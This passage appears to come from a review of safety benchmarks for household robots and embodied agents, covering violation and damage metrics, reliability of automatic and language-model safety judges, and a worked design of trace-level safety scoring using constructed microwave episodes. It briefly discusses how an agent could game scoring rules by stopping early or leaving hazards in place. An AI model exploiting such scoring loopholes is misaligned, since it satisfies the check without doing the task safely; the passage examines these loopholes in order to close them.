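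Violations were much more common in *SafeStage*, where 70% of attempts with the plain instruction broke the task's single safety condition. In the *SafeManip* kitchens, at most 42% of attempts broke a rule, even though the monitors checked many rules at once. One would expect more violations in scenes built around a hazard than in ordinary chores, but the robots, controllers and rules also differed.

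### Damage as a continuous quantity

Most of these tests give a yes-or-no answer, so chipping a cup counts the same as smashing a television. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji and colleagues measure how much damage each object suffers. They give each object, and the robot itself, a health value that starts at 100 and falls with damage from force, temperature or liquid.

To calculate mechanical damage, the program first splits the contact forces on an object into two parts. $F_\parallel$ is the part along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a knock or a fall. $F_\perp$ is the rest, which captures steady squeezing or pressing. The damage at step $t$ is

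$$d(t) = \Lambda \max\bigl(\alpha F_\parallel(t) + \beta F_\perp(t) - E,\; 0\bigr).$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force. A paper cup, for example, would have a high $\beta$ because it crumples easily when squeezed. $E$ is the load the object can bear without harm, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly the object loses health above that load.

For example, suppose a glass has $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $E = 20$ newtons and $\Lambda = 0.5$. Setting it down with a load of 15 newtons does no damage. A knock of 60 newtons that lasts one step removes $0.5 \times 40 = 20$ points. Squeezing it with 24 newtons removes 2 points per step, so ten steps also remove 20 points.

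Lost health never comes back, so a designer could add "every object has a health above 95" to an ordinary goal condition. However, health only measures damage that has already happened, so a knife on the edge of a counter loses no health until it falls. Someone also has to choose the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$, $E$ and $\Lambda$ for each object.

*OopsieVerse* includes 32 tasks, most of which have a shortcut that risks damage. Balaji and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf GR00T model on eight tasks or parts of tasks in two simulators.

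| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% |
| Move an object from the counter to the microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera | 8% | 4% |

On average, the robot completed the task in 60% of attempts but did so without damage in only 11%, so about four in five successes were unsafe. Under this strict definition of safety, any recorded damage, however slight, makes an attempt unsafe. The sample is also small. The paper reports 30 attempts per task, but the per-task percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests there were 25.

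### Robots that are safe because they do little

In *ManiGuard*, Peng and colleagues separate robots that act safely from robots that hardly act. The benchmark has 200 tasks, such as taking a mug from a crowded table without toppling anything, or putting a lid on a container before carrying it. Variations in the objects' colours and positions, the wording and the background bring the total to 1,000 scenarios. An attempt counts as engaged once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task. The overall violation rate is then a product:

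$$\text{violation rate} = \text{share of attempts engaged} \times \text{violation rate among engaged attempts}.$$

Before any training on these tasks, three controllers succeeded in at most 1.8% of attempts but broke no rule in 78% to 83% of attempts. In at least half of those apparently safe attempts, the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues then trained controllers on demonstrations that met the goal and broke no rule, with the following effect on $\pi_{0.5}$:

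| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Engaged | Violations among engaged attempts | Violations among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 54% | 22% |
| After training | 84% | 21% | 18% |

Training more than halved the violation rate among engaged attempts, but the robot engaged twice as often, so the overall rate barely fell. For another controller, $\pi_0$, the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8% even though the rate among engaged attempts fell. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would wrongly conclude that $\pi_0$ had become more likely to commit a violation once engaged.

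The trained controllers completed between 7.5% and 29.8% of attempts safely, and 6% to 21% of their successes were unsafe, far below the 71% in *SafeStage*, whose controllers had no training on its tasks. Results varied widely by type of task. No controller broke a rule when taking an object from a crowded table, but every trained controller had a safe success rate below 2% on placing objects in a cabinet and on cleaning a dusty container before pouring food into it.

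The monitor in *ManiGuard* lets an attempt continue after a violation, so it can distinguish an unsafe success from an unsafe failure. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that test movement and 15 that test whether a model recognises unsafe instructions. In the movement tasks, any violation instead ends the attempt and counts as a failure. The success rate therefore counts only safe successes, but nobody can know how many of the interrupted attempts would have reached the goal.

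Reporting collisions separately shows that a robot can avoid them and still fail the task. In the hardest tasks that required avoiding a simulated human hand holding an object, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 51.3% of attempts, collided in 10.0%, and failed without a collision in the other 39%. Cui and colleagues found that in such failures, robots often stopped, wavered until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. A planning program with complete information about the scene succeeded in 87.0% of attempts without any collisions, so most of the robot's failures were avoidable.

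### Re-scoring the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge

Rasouli and colleagues applied safety measures to BEHAVIOR. They reran the 2025 challenge's winner, Robot Learning Collective, and its runner-up, Comet, on 20 of the 50 tasks. They chose moderately difficult tasks in which the robot has to deal with objects that the goal doesn't mention, such as a chopping board.

If a task has $N$ sub-goals and $g_i$ is 1 when sub-goal $i$ holds at the end and 0 otherwise, the ordinary score $Q$ is the average of the $g_i$. Their main safety measure is

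$$sQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, p_i\, h_i .$$

The placement factor $p_i$ is 0 if an object that should stand upright, such as a bottle, has tilted more than 30 degrees from its original orientation. The handling factor $h_i$ is 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled a critical object, such as a plate or a toaster. The last state is enough to determine $p_i$, but determining $h_i$ requires the trace. In one example, a robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It puts all three inside but drops the mixer on the way and leaves the door open, so $Q$ is 3/4 and $sQ$ is 2/4.

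Another measure, $seQ$, adds $M$ sub-goals for supporting objects such as the chopping board:

$$seQ = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, p_i\, h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j}{N+M} .$$

Here $s_j$ is 0 if the robot's handling of object $j$ causes a hazard, such as a fall, or moves the object more than 10 centimetres. Merely touching it is allowed. The highest possible $seQ$ in the table is the score the entry would have received if the robot had left every supporting object safely in place.

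| Entry | $Q$ | $sQ$ | $seQ$ | Highest possible $seQ$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 0.256 | 0.239 | 0.356 | 0.395 |
| Comet | 0.192 | 0.173 | 0.304 | 0.338 |

The safety penalty lowers the scores by only 7% and 10%, which understates how often the robots committed violations. Per run, the winner averaged 0.53 violations involving target objects and 0.35 involving supporting objects. Many of the target-object violations had no effect on $sQ$ because the affected sub-goal had already failed and scored zero. When cooking bacon, for example, Comet averaged 4.8 violations with target objects, yet its $Q$ and $sQ$ were both 0.057. Robots also often failed to grasp an object or reach the right position, which left them little chance to do damage later in the task.

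The added sub-goals make $seQ$ higher than $Q$ because a robot gets credit for supporting objects it never touches. In the cabbage-cooking task, the winner met none of the original sub-goals and disturbed supporting objects 1.5 times per run on average. It still scored 0.389, while a robot that stood still would have scored 0.556. The gap between $seQ$ and its highest possible value is therefore more informative than $seQ$ itself.

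These entries are no longer the state of the art. On the 50 tasks from 2025, Larchenko and colleagues raised their $Q$ from 0.260 to 0.371 in 2026, with a 25% shorter time limit. Applying $sQ$ to the newer entries would be a better test, because a robot that meets more sub-goals has more points to lose through careless handling.

### Safety instructions and safe demonstrations

In IS-Bench, stating the safety conditions in the prompt raised the average safe success rate of language-model agents. In *SafeStage*, specific warnings instead lowered the controllers' success rate from 33.7% to 22.0% and their safe success rate from 9.8% to 5.9%. One warning told the robot that a bottle was resting against the coffee can and that it had to move the bottle first. The warnings reduced violations on tasks with a hazard in the result, but 83% of the successes on those tasks were still unsafe, compared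 with 84% without the warnings.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an exploratory test with a GR00T controller. A long prompt listing eight kinds of safety rule cut the controller's success rate from 43.9% to 6.9%, while the share of attempts with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%. They suggest the effect of a safety prompt may depend on how it relates to the instructions in the controller's training data.

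Peng and colleagues tested something close to this by including the safety requirement in the instructions during both training and testing. For $\pi_{0.5}$, a requirement in plain English raised the share of engaged attempts without a violation from 61.0% to 73.5% on tasks where the robot had to close a jar before lifting it, but lowered it from 69.7% to 61.5% on tasks with stacked objects. Unfamiliar wording is therefore at most part of the problem.

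General-purpose models follow instructions better, but some don't act on the hazards they notice. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) had six models control a simulated arm using ready-made skills. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took the hazardous action in at most 10% of episodes, compared with 80% to 90% for three open-weight models. These rates come from versions of the tasks in which refusing was the only safe response, so they don't show how often a model can finish a chore safely.

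Safer training data has worked better than warnings. Rasouli and colleagues note that the human demonstrations in BEHAVIOR rarely contain violations, but robots trained on them still handle objects unsafely. Removing unsafe examples therefore can't solve the whole problem, but it can help when the data include both safe and unsafe demonstrations. In *OopsieVerse*, a robot trained on all the demonstrations wiped a countertop successfully in every attempt but safely in only 35% of them. Training only on episodes in which every object kept a health of at least 95 substantially raised the safe success rates across five tasks.

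Safe success also rose when Balaji and colleagues subtracted damage from the reward. It went from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, from almost zero to more than 80% for placing a plate, and from 13% to 33% for putting a cereal box on a shelf.

Adding more safe demonstrations doesn't always help. Peng and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task. On the crowded-table tasks, where the robot never broke a rule, the extra demonstrations mainly helped it finish the task. On the cabinet tasks, safe success stayed near zero regardless of the number of demonstrations. Peng and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need examples of near-failures and recoveries, which flawless demonstrations don't include.

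### Tests on physical robots

Two of these studies also used a real Franka arm. Balaji and colleagues tested robots on shelving a cereal box near fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop, with ten attempts at each task. The robot trained without damage information behaved unsafely in 75% of attempts, compared with 15% for the one trained on filtered demonstrations. Their completion rates were similar, at 70% and 75%. The robots received the positions of objects directly instead of finding them in camera images, so the test was easier than a normal kitchen in that respect.

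Peng and colleagues compared simulated and physical attempts in 12 matched combinations of controller and scene, with 30 attempts of each kind per combination. Safe success rates in simulation and on the real robot had a correlation of 0.88, and the three controllers ranked in the same order in both settings. The correlation for violation rates was only 0.09. An operator judged the physical attempts while monitors judged the simulated ones, so some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. On this evidence, a simulator can help researchers choose the controller that completes more tasks safely, but it can't predict how often that controller will commit a violation.

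## How far the safety checks themselves can be trusted

Every figure for unsafe successes depends on how a program, a person or a language model classifies attempts as safe or unsafe. Robots look more dangerous than they are if a program counts ordinary contact as a collision, and safer than they are if it misses real hazards. Several research groups have therefore compared their checks with human judgement.

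### Automatic checks compared with human reviewers

Luo and colleagues had people watch videos of 240 attempts from *SafeStage*, 80 for each type of hazard. The reviewers knew each task's safety requirement but not the program's verdict, and labelled every attempt safe or unsafe. They agreed with 95.8% of the program's violation reports (its precision), and the program flagged 98.8% of the attempts they judged unsafe (its recall). The counts below follow from the published percentages.

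| Location of the hazard | Both: unsafe | Only the program: unsafe | Only the reviewers: unsafe | Both: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting arrangement | 73 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Movement | 54 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| Result | 33 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| Total | 160 | 7 | 2 | 71 |

The reviewers and the program disagreed on nine of 240 attempts, far too few for checking errors to account for the 71% of successes in *SafeStage* that were classed as unsafe. The evidence is weakest for hazards in the starting arrangement, where the reviewers considered only seven attempts safe and the program flagged two of those. If the program wrongly flagged the same share of all safe attempts at these tasks, the true safe success rate would be about 5% instead of 3.8%.

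Video is an imperfect reference because, as Luo and colleagues point out, it can be hard to see brief contacts, small clearance violations and slight changes in geometry. Their program registers a contact once the force exceeds 0.1 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-gram coin, for several frames. In seven of the nine disagreements, only the program reported a violation, as one would expect if the reviewers missed light touches. But a touch that light may be harmless, and the comparison can't show whether it is, because the reviewers applied the benchmark's own safety requirements.

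Huang and colleagues tested the *SafeManip* monitors on recordings of people steering the robots by remote control. A monitor prone to false alarms should raise many on these recordings too. On the kitchen tasks, the monitors flagged a violation in 0.73% of rule checks, compared with 6.6% for the AI controllers. On the tabletop tasks, the rates were 0.10% and 0.8%. Human auditors reviewed all 81 flagged violations in the recordings, plus 19 checks that the monitors had passed, and confirmed all 100 verdicts.

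This is good evidence that false alarms are infrequent, but weaker evidence about missed violations. With only 19 correct passes, the true share of wrong passes could be as high as about 15% at the 95% confidence level, more than twice the controllers' violation rate. The audit was also not blind, because the viewing software displayed the monitor's verdict and a timeline of the conditions behind it. All 100 cases came from human operators, so they don't show how well the monitors work on the retries and fumbled grasps of a failing controller.

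### Severity ratings from language models

CAPSafe counts an episode as unsafe however minor the hazard, so Farag and colleagues also had Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each rate the seriousness of its 41 causes of hazard from 1 to 10. The benchmark averages the two scores for each cause and sorts the causes into four levels. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.94, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

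Three people from the researchers' own organisation then compared 30 pairs of hazards and decided by majority which was worse. Their decisions matched the ratings on 28 pairs (93.3%), but with so few pairs the true rate could be from about 79% to 98%. Guessing would give 50%, and some pairs were probably easy, since the two hazards always came from different levels and those levels were not adjacent in half the pairs. GPT-5.2 judged every possible pair from different levels and agreed with the ratings on 84%.

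These tests support the order in which the hazards are ranked, but nothing shows that a hazard rated 8 does twice the harm of one rated 4, so an average severity score would be hard to interpret. Injury records would be a firmer basis for the ratings. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot unsafe actions in household videos, already uses reports from about 100 US hospitals to find hazards, and similar data could test severity ratings.

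### Language models as judges of actions and plans

In CAPSafe's single-action test, a model reads a description of a home and decides whether one action would be safe there. The test has 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples, but most actions in a real chore are harmless. The last column therefore shows what share of a model's warnings would be correct if only one action in 20 were unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions accepted | Correct warnings if 5% of actions are unsafe |
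|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 24% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 28% |

False alarms accumulate over a plan, and CAPSafe tasks average about 22 steps. If each model's errors were independent across steps, Gemini-3-pro would accept every step of a completely safe 22-step plan less than 1% of the time, and Qwen3-32B 22% of the time. A model that judges one action at a time can flag cases for a person to check, but its judgments make poor safety labels for whole episodes.

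In SafeAgentBench, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 inspect each planned step and halt the plan if a step looked unsafe. The filter blocked some dangerous actions, but it also rejected many safe tasks and barely improved safety on the longer chores.

GPT-4 did better as a judge of whole plans. Yin and colleagues collected 1,008 human ratings, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 90.4% to 91.9% of cases, depending on the type of task. On the longer chores, GPT-4 was the only judge, and it disagreed with people 9% of the time. The agent KARMA's rate of unsafe completions on those chores was 11%, so the judge's errors could account for much of it.

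For the 300 detailed dangerous instructions, Yin and colleagues report results from both GPT-4 and the simulator, and the two methods rank the agents differently. Lota-Bench carried out 60% of the instructions by the simulator's check, the most of any agent, but 38% by GPT-4's, which placed it sixth. Another agent, MLDT, scored 54% in the simulator and 69% with GPT-4. Physics glitches can make a sound plan fail in the simulator, which may explain MLDT's lower score there. They can't explain Lota-Bench's result, because its score was higher in the simulator than with GPT-4.

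### Judging robot motion from images

Judging motion is harder for general-purpose models. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 300 questions. Each question gave camera views, the robot's current position and its next commands, and asked whether executing them would cause a hazard, such as a collision or a dropped object, within about a second. Scores are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe motions accepted, so guessing gives 50%. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 73.0%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%. In questions about a knife and a person's hand, the models reacted to the presence of the knife rather than the position of the hand. With richer inputs and an example of each type of hazard, the best score rose to 81.0%.

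A far smaller model that Shan and colleagues trained on about 25,000 short stretches of robot motion reached 94.2%. But on four tasks absent from its training data, its balanced accuracy was only 75.9%. The training labels came from events that occurred when the robot carried out the commands, such as contacts and falls. In a blind audit, two annotators agreed with 95.7% of a random sample of these labels. That figure probably overstates the labelling method's accuracy a little, because the team had already removed ambiguous cases it couldn't resolve.

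*SafeCasa* (2026) tests models on recordings of household robots, shown as a grid of frames from several cameras. In the unsafe cases, the frames cluster around the moment the danger begins, which the researchers already know. A judge of new recordings would have to find that moment itself, so its accuracy would probably be lower. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three models in three case studies. The models could give useful warnings before unsafe events, but the best set-up depended on the safety objective. These models had to predict an outcome, which should be harder than judging a finished recording.

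Video judges of task success are more accurate, at least on familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model to decide whether a robot had completed its task from ten frames, plus any final images from other cameras. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 new attempts by a type of robot it had trained on. With unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89.0% of the time, compared with 90.0% before this training. Safety is harder to judge from a few frames because a brief knock can fall between two of them, whereas success is often visible at the end.

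### Thresholds and rules

People choose the thresholds in these checks by hand, and different thresholds could give different results. Huang and colleagues varied seven of *SafeManip*'s thresholds one at a time and reran the monitors on the human recordings. Changing six of them altered no verdicts. The seventh sets how long a forbidden contact can last before it counts. At the default of 20 frames, or one second, the verdicts matched the human audit in all 100 cases, but at two seconds agreement fell to 75%. The test is lenient because human operators seldom come close to breaking a rule, and clumsy controllers probably produce more borderline cases.

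The objection applies more strongly to *OopsieVerse*, where Balaji and colleagues set the fragility of each object by hand. A wineglass takes no damage from a 15-newton impact but loses all 100 health points in a single step at 16. A coffee cup withstands 150 newtons and loses all its health in one step only at 250. Users can edit these values, so two laboratories could report different damage for the same motion. Comparisons between robots tested with the same values are more reliable than any single damage rate.

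*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reduces the dependence on a single cut-off by measuring how far the worst violation exceeds its limit. This distinguishes small violations from large ones, but someone still has to choose the limit.

Language models also helped write many of the rules. In SafeAgentBench, GPT-4 drafted the tasks and goal conditions, powered the main agents and judged many of the plans. If GPT-4 misses a type of hazard, that hazard may be absent from the tasks, the plans and the verdicts. Yin and colleagues reduced this risk by reviewing every instruction and goal condition by hand.

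*SafeManip* used a language model more narrowly to help fill in a catalogue of objects and their properties, such as whether they are fragile or can go in a microwave. The catalogue has 1,569 entries, some taken from the simulator and others derived from fixed rules. A wrong entry affects every rule that uses it, but a person can find and correct it because each entry is explicit. Errors are much harder to locate inside a language model that judges plans directly.

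### Hazards that nobody listed

A program can check only the hazards on its list. Farag and colleagues acknowledge that CAPSafe's 41 causes may omit rare hazards, and that its scenes mainly reflect European and North American homes. Huang and colleagues drew on a manual on workplace hazards and a food hygiene code, both from the US government. These sources and the hospital reports in *HomeSafe-Bench* describe accidents that already happen to people. A robot may cause new ones, such as trapping a child's fingers in its arm.

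A safety check that raises few false alarms but has an incomplete list of hazards will count too few unsafe episodes. The finding that many successes are unsafe therefore still holds, but a high safe success rate is weaker evidence that a robot is safe.

### From simulated scores to physical robots

Simulators register only the kinds of damage their designers modelled. *OopsieVerse* can simulate damage from heat and liquids only in OmniGibson, because the other simulator, RoboCasa, doesn't supply the necessary data. Luo and colleagues note that their simulator doesn't fully capture material damage, deformation, or errors in sensors and motors.

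The automatic checks also read exact positions, speeds and contacts from the simulator. This helps in a laboratory because the scorer doesn't have to guess and the robot never sees the data. To run the same checks in a real home, engineers would have to estimate these quantities from cameras and force sensors. Huang and colleagues say that researchers would then need to measure how much sensor errors degrade the monitors, which they leave to future work.

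None of these studies shows that a violation rate or damage score from a simulator predicts how often a physical robot will cause harm. Balaji and colleagues did not compare their calculated damage with measurements of real breakage. Their trials on a physical arm suggest that the score is useful for training, since the robot behaved unsafely much less often when trained on low-damage demonstrations. But the robot made only 20 attempts with each training method, and comparing two methods can't show how closely simulated damage tracks real damage.

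Shan and colleagues also tested their hazard detector on a physical robot, in scenes they had arranged to be dangerous. Two observers who didn't know whether the detector was on watched video of the runs and found hazards in 43 of 60 without it and 6 of 60 with it. The researchers had first adapted the detector with 258 human-checked examples from the real robot, so the result doesn't show that simulated data alone would have been enough.

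In the most direct comparison, Peng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between simulated and physical violation rates. This estimate is too imprecise to show that simulated rates are useless. With 12 combinations of controller and scene, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6. Each rate also came from only 30 attempts, and two such batches by the same robot would often differ by 10 percentage points by chance.

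*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) describes another benchmark, RoboHarm, that runs both in simulation and on a real robot. It tests whether AI agents carry out mostly harmless-sounding requests that the scene makes dangerous. Comparing the two could show whether an agent that declines a request in simulation also declines it on a real robot, but would show less about collisions and spills during ordinary chores.

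## How a process-level safety score could be built

Scoring the whole trace requires more design decisions than scoring the final state. The designer must choose the safety conditions and when each applies, decide how long to keep watching and who ends the episode, and separate hazards the agent caused from those already present. Published benchmarks differ on these choices, and each choice affects how much the score rewards careful behavior.

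### Four constructed episodes

The four episodes below are constructed examples, not recordings of a real agent. They simplify the potato task in CAPSafe. Farag and colleagues list a metal spoon inside the microwave as one of the task's hazards and require the microwave to be off and closed afterwards.

At the start, a plate and a potato slice are on the counter. The microwave is closed and off, with a spoon inside. The goal condition has two predicates: the slice is on the plate, and the slice is hot. "Heat slice" means switching the microwave on and waiting a minute. The microwave then keeps running until someone switches it off.

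| Step | Clean | Erased | Left on | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open microwave | Open microwave | Open microwave | Stop |
| 2 | Move spoon to counter | Put slice on plate | Move spoon to counter | |
| 3 | Put slice on plate | Put plate in microwave | Put slice on plate | |
| 4 | Put plate in microwave | Close microwave | Put plate in microwave | |
| 5 | Close microwave | Heat slice | Close microwave | |
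| 6 | Heat slice | Switch off microwave | Heat slice | |
| 7 | Switch off microwave | Open microwave | Stop | |
| 8 | Stop | Move spoon to counter | | |
| 9 | | Close microwave | | |
| 10 | | Stop | | |

The "clean" and "erased" episodes end in the same state, although in "erased" the microwave ran for a minute with metal inside.

### Choosing the conditions

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that a safety specification should state who or what it protects, the hazard, when the condition applies and what the agent may do. It also recommends checking safety during the episode and at the end. In the potato task, the hazard is metal in a running microwave, and the condition must hold whenever the microwave is on. The agent also needs permission to move the spoon, which the instruction doesn't mention. Without that permission, the agent could not heat the slice safely in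 this microwave and should refuse or ask for help.

Designers can write conditions separately for each task, as Luo and colleagues did for their 97 scenes. This allows precise checks. In their view, whether it is dangerous to put a hammer into a bin with a fragile object depends on the hammer's path, its distance from the object and where it comes to rest. But every new task needs more work.

A language model can help draft the safety rules. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the safety principles of IS-Bench into predicates and triggers. For *SafeRelBench*, GPT-5 wrote general safety tips, and people checked that the resulting risks were reasonable and the tasks still possible. Reviewers can spot a wrong rule more easily than a missing one, so the list of hazards should also draw on other sources, such as accident records.

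Rules about object properties need less work per task. Farag and colleagues define 41 causes of hazard, each combining an action, some object categories and the property values that make the action dangerous. Applying these definitions to 181 simulated homes produced 732,370 action-home pairs, each labelled safe or unsafe.

A general check for disturbance can catch some of the damage that no rule covers. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021) counts a robot's success as free of disturbance only if the final displacement of other objects is below about 1 centimetre. *Inhabitant* (2026), in which a language model directs a simulated human body, counts objects outside the task that end more than 5 centimetres from where they started, and reports this number separately from success. A cup that ends 3 centimetres away would fail the first test but would not be counted by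 the second. Neither test detects a cup that the agent knocks over and puts back.

In the potato task, a disturbance check would flag every episode except "idle", because the agent moves the spoon in the other three. The check therefore needs an exception for objects that a safety rule requires the agent to move. With that exception, a practical score would combine property rules for common hazards, task-specific rules for unusual arrangements and a disturbance count for everything else.

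### Triggers

A badly chosen trigger can make a sensible rule unfair. If the rule were "there is never metal in the microwave", all four episodes would break it in their first state. A rule that the agent must remove the spoon before putting the plate in would penalize an agent that put the plate in, took the spoon out and then switched the microwave on, which is just as safe. The trigger should be the microwave switching on, because that is what makes the metal dangerous.

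It is also better to define a trigger by a change in the home than by the agent's command. If only the command "switch on" counts, a robot that switches something on by bumping the button with its elbow does not trigger the rule. Robots that control their joints directly issue no such commands, so a program has to infer what they are doing. In *SafeManip*, Huang and colleagues count a pick-up attempt as starting when the gripper is within 5 centimetres of an object and has been approaching it for half a second. Each approach can fire the trigger only once, so a robot that hesitates does not set it off repeatedly.

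Three rules are enough for the potato task:

- **Metal rule:** when the microwave comes on, there is no metal inside.
- **Power rule:** after the microwave comes on, the agent switches it off again by the deadline.
- **Door rule:** after the microwave door opens, the agent closes it by the deadline.

### Deadlines

The simplest deadline is the end of the episode, which is how Choi and colleagues read the end-of-task conditions in IS-Bench. This suits a cupboard door, which is only a minor nuisance while open. A shorter deadline makes sense when the danger grows with time, as with a lit burner or an open fridge.

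Huang and colleagues allow five seconds for an object to settle after the robot releases it. Without a limit, the rule could fail only at the last frame, leaving no time to observe whether the robot recovers. They chose the exact length by judgement, since the settling times they measured tailed off gradually with no obvious cut-off. They decided against a longer limit because 22% of the slowest cases never settled during the recording.

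The deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. If the microwave had to be off within five seconds of coming on, it could not heat the slice, so the clock for the power rule should start when the slice is hot.

An agent may also stop before the deadline arrives. In "left on", the agent stops as soon as the slice is hot, so even a deadline of a few seconds would not have passed. The evaluator should count any duty still unmet when the agent stops as a violation. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the rule by stopping early.

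This does not penalize "idle", because the power and door rules apply only after the agent has acted. Peng and colleagues point out that a rule requiring a precaution whether or not the agent ever does the risky action would classify an inactive robot as unsafe.

### Ending the episode and watching afterwards

If the simulator ended the episode as soon as both goal predicates were true, as in BEHAVIOR, the "clean" episode would end after step 6 with the microwave running. It would then be identical to the "left on" episode. The agent should therefore decide when to stop, within a generous time limit.

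Many robot controllers have no stop signal. For these, the simulator could keep running for a fixed period after the goal first becomes true, long enough for the clean-up steps in a safe demonstration, and then test the goal again. Peng and colleagues end an episode after the goal has held for ten consecutive steps. This rule excludes momentary successes but leaves the robot little time to switch anything off.

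Extra time also gives the robot a chance to cause new problems. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a benchmark for robots that tidy simulated homes, labels an attempt "success then excessive collisions" when the robot completes the job and then hits too many things. It uses "dubious success" when the robot opens something as instructed and then accidentally closes it.

Luo and colleagues keep the robot still and observe the scene for five seconds. This can detect a bottle sliding off a shelf, but not the robot's arm knocking it off while withdrawing. An evaluator can cover both cases by letting the robot finish moving, then freezing it and watching until everything has come to rest or a time limit expires.

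A short watch would still miss harm that develops slowly. In "left on", a five-second watch would probably show only a microwave running normally. The power rule detects the problem without waiting for damage.

### Precautions and path length

The shortest plan that meets the potato goal takes five actions: open the microwave, put the slice on the plate, put the plate in, close the door and heat the slice. This plan leaves the spoon inside and the microwave on. If ALFRED's path weighting used it as the demonstration, an episode with added mitigation steps would score lower for being longer. A designer could correct this bias by not counting mitigation steps, or by using the seven actions of the "clean" episode as the demonstration.

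| Episode | Actions | Unsafe 5-action demonstration | Mitigation steps not counted | Safe 7-action demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Erased | 9 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Left on | 6 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the unsafe demonstration, leaving the microwave on scores higher than switching it off. Ignoring mitigation steps removes that incentive, but it also removes the penalty for the extra steps in "erased", which the agent needed only because it had forgotten the spoon. Someone would also have to decide which steps count as mitigation.

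The safe demonstration is the better choice because it gives the agent enough steps for the necessary precautions and still penalizes wasted ones. It doesn't distinguish "clean" from "left on", but the safety rules do. Benchmarks with a verified safe plan for every task, such as IS-Bench, already have the necessary demonstrations.

### Hazards the agent found

A final-state predicate requiring the microwave to contain no metal would penalize the "idle" agent for the spoon, which was there before any of the agents arrived. The metal rule does not, because it applies only when the microwave comes on.

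Collisions and falls need a different method, since they may have no clear triggering action. Huang and colleagues ignore any contact present in the first frame until it has ended at least once. Peng and colleagues reject starting scenes that already break certain rules, and do not count violations that happen before the robot first touches a relevant object.

The verdict in their formula depends only on the first violation in the episode. If an object fell over before the robot touched anything, the formula would also excuse whatever the robot broke later. This never happened in their experiments, but it could in a simulation that includes other people. Excusing each early violation separately would fix this flaw.

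One mistake can also be counted several times. If a robot pulls a can out from under a bottle, the bottle may fall, hit a glass and end up on the floor. Luo and colleagues count only the earliest point at which safety should have changed the robot's behaviour. Huang and colleagues similarly leave hygiene out of their test of whether it is safe to put an object down, so that contamination counts under only one rule.

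Some hazards have nothing to do with the chore. Suppose a burner is already on when the robot comes to heat the potato. The robot commits no violation by leaving it on, and somebody may be about to use it, but a helpful robot would at least mention it. A benchmark could separately measure the share of such hazards that the robot removes or reports, provided the specification defines what the robot may touch.

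Running every scene with an inactive agent would help identify which incidents the agent causes. If an object falls over even when the agent does nothing, the scene is at fault.

### Scoring the four episodes

The next table gives four scores for each constructed episode. The final-state score is the share of goal predicates that hold at the end. The version with safety predicates adds three more: the microwave is off, it is closed, and it contains no metal. Safe success requires that both goal predicates hold and no rule is broken. The last column is the number of violations divided by the number of triggers for the metal, power and door rules, with the end of the episode as the deadline.

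| Episode | Final-state score | With safety predicates | Safe success | Violations per trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2/2 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 1 | 0/3 = 0 |
| Erased | 2/2 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Left on | 2/2 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Idle | 0/2 = 0 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0 | 0/0, undefined |
| All four | 0.75 | 0.80 | 25% | 2/10 = 0.20 |

Adding safety predicates lowers the score of "left on" but raises the average from 0.75 to 0.80, because "idle" gets credit for a microwave that was already off and closed. An all-or-nothing version would avoid this and pass only "clean" and "erased". No version using only these five predicates can separate "clean" from "erased".

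Safe success separates them but gives "erased", "left on" and "idle" the same zero. The rate of violations per trigger is lower for "erased" than for "left on", but the difference isn't useful. It exists only because the agent opened the door a second time to remove the spoon, which added a trigger to the count.

### Comparing the measures

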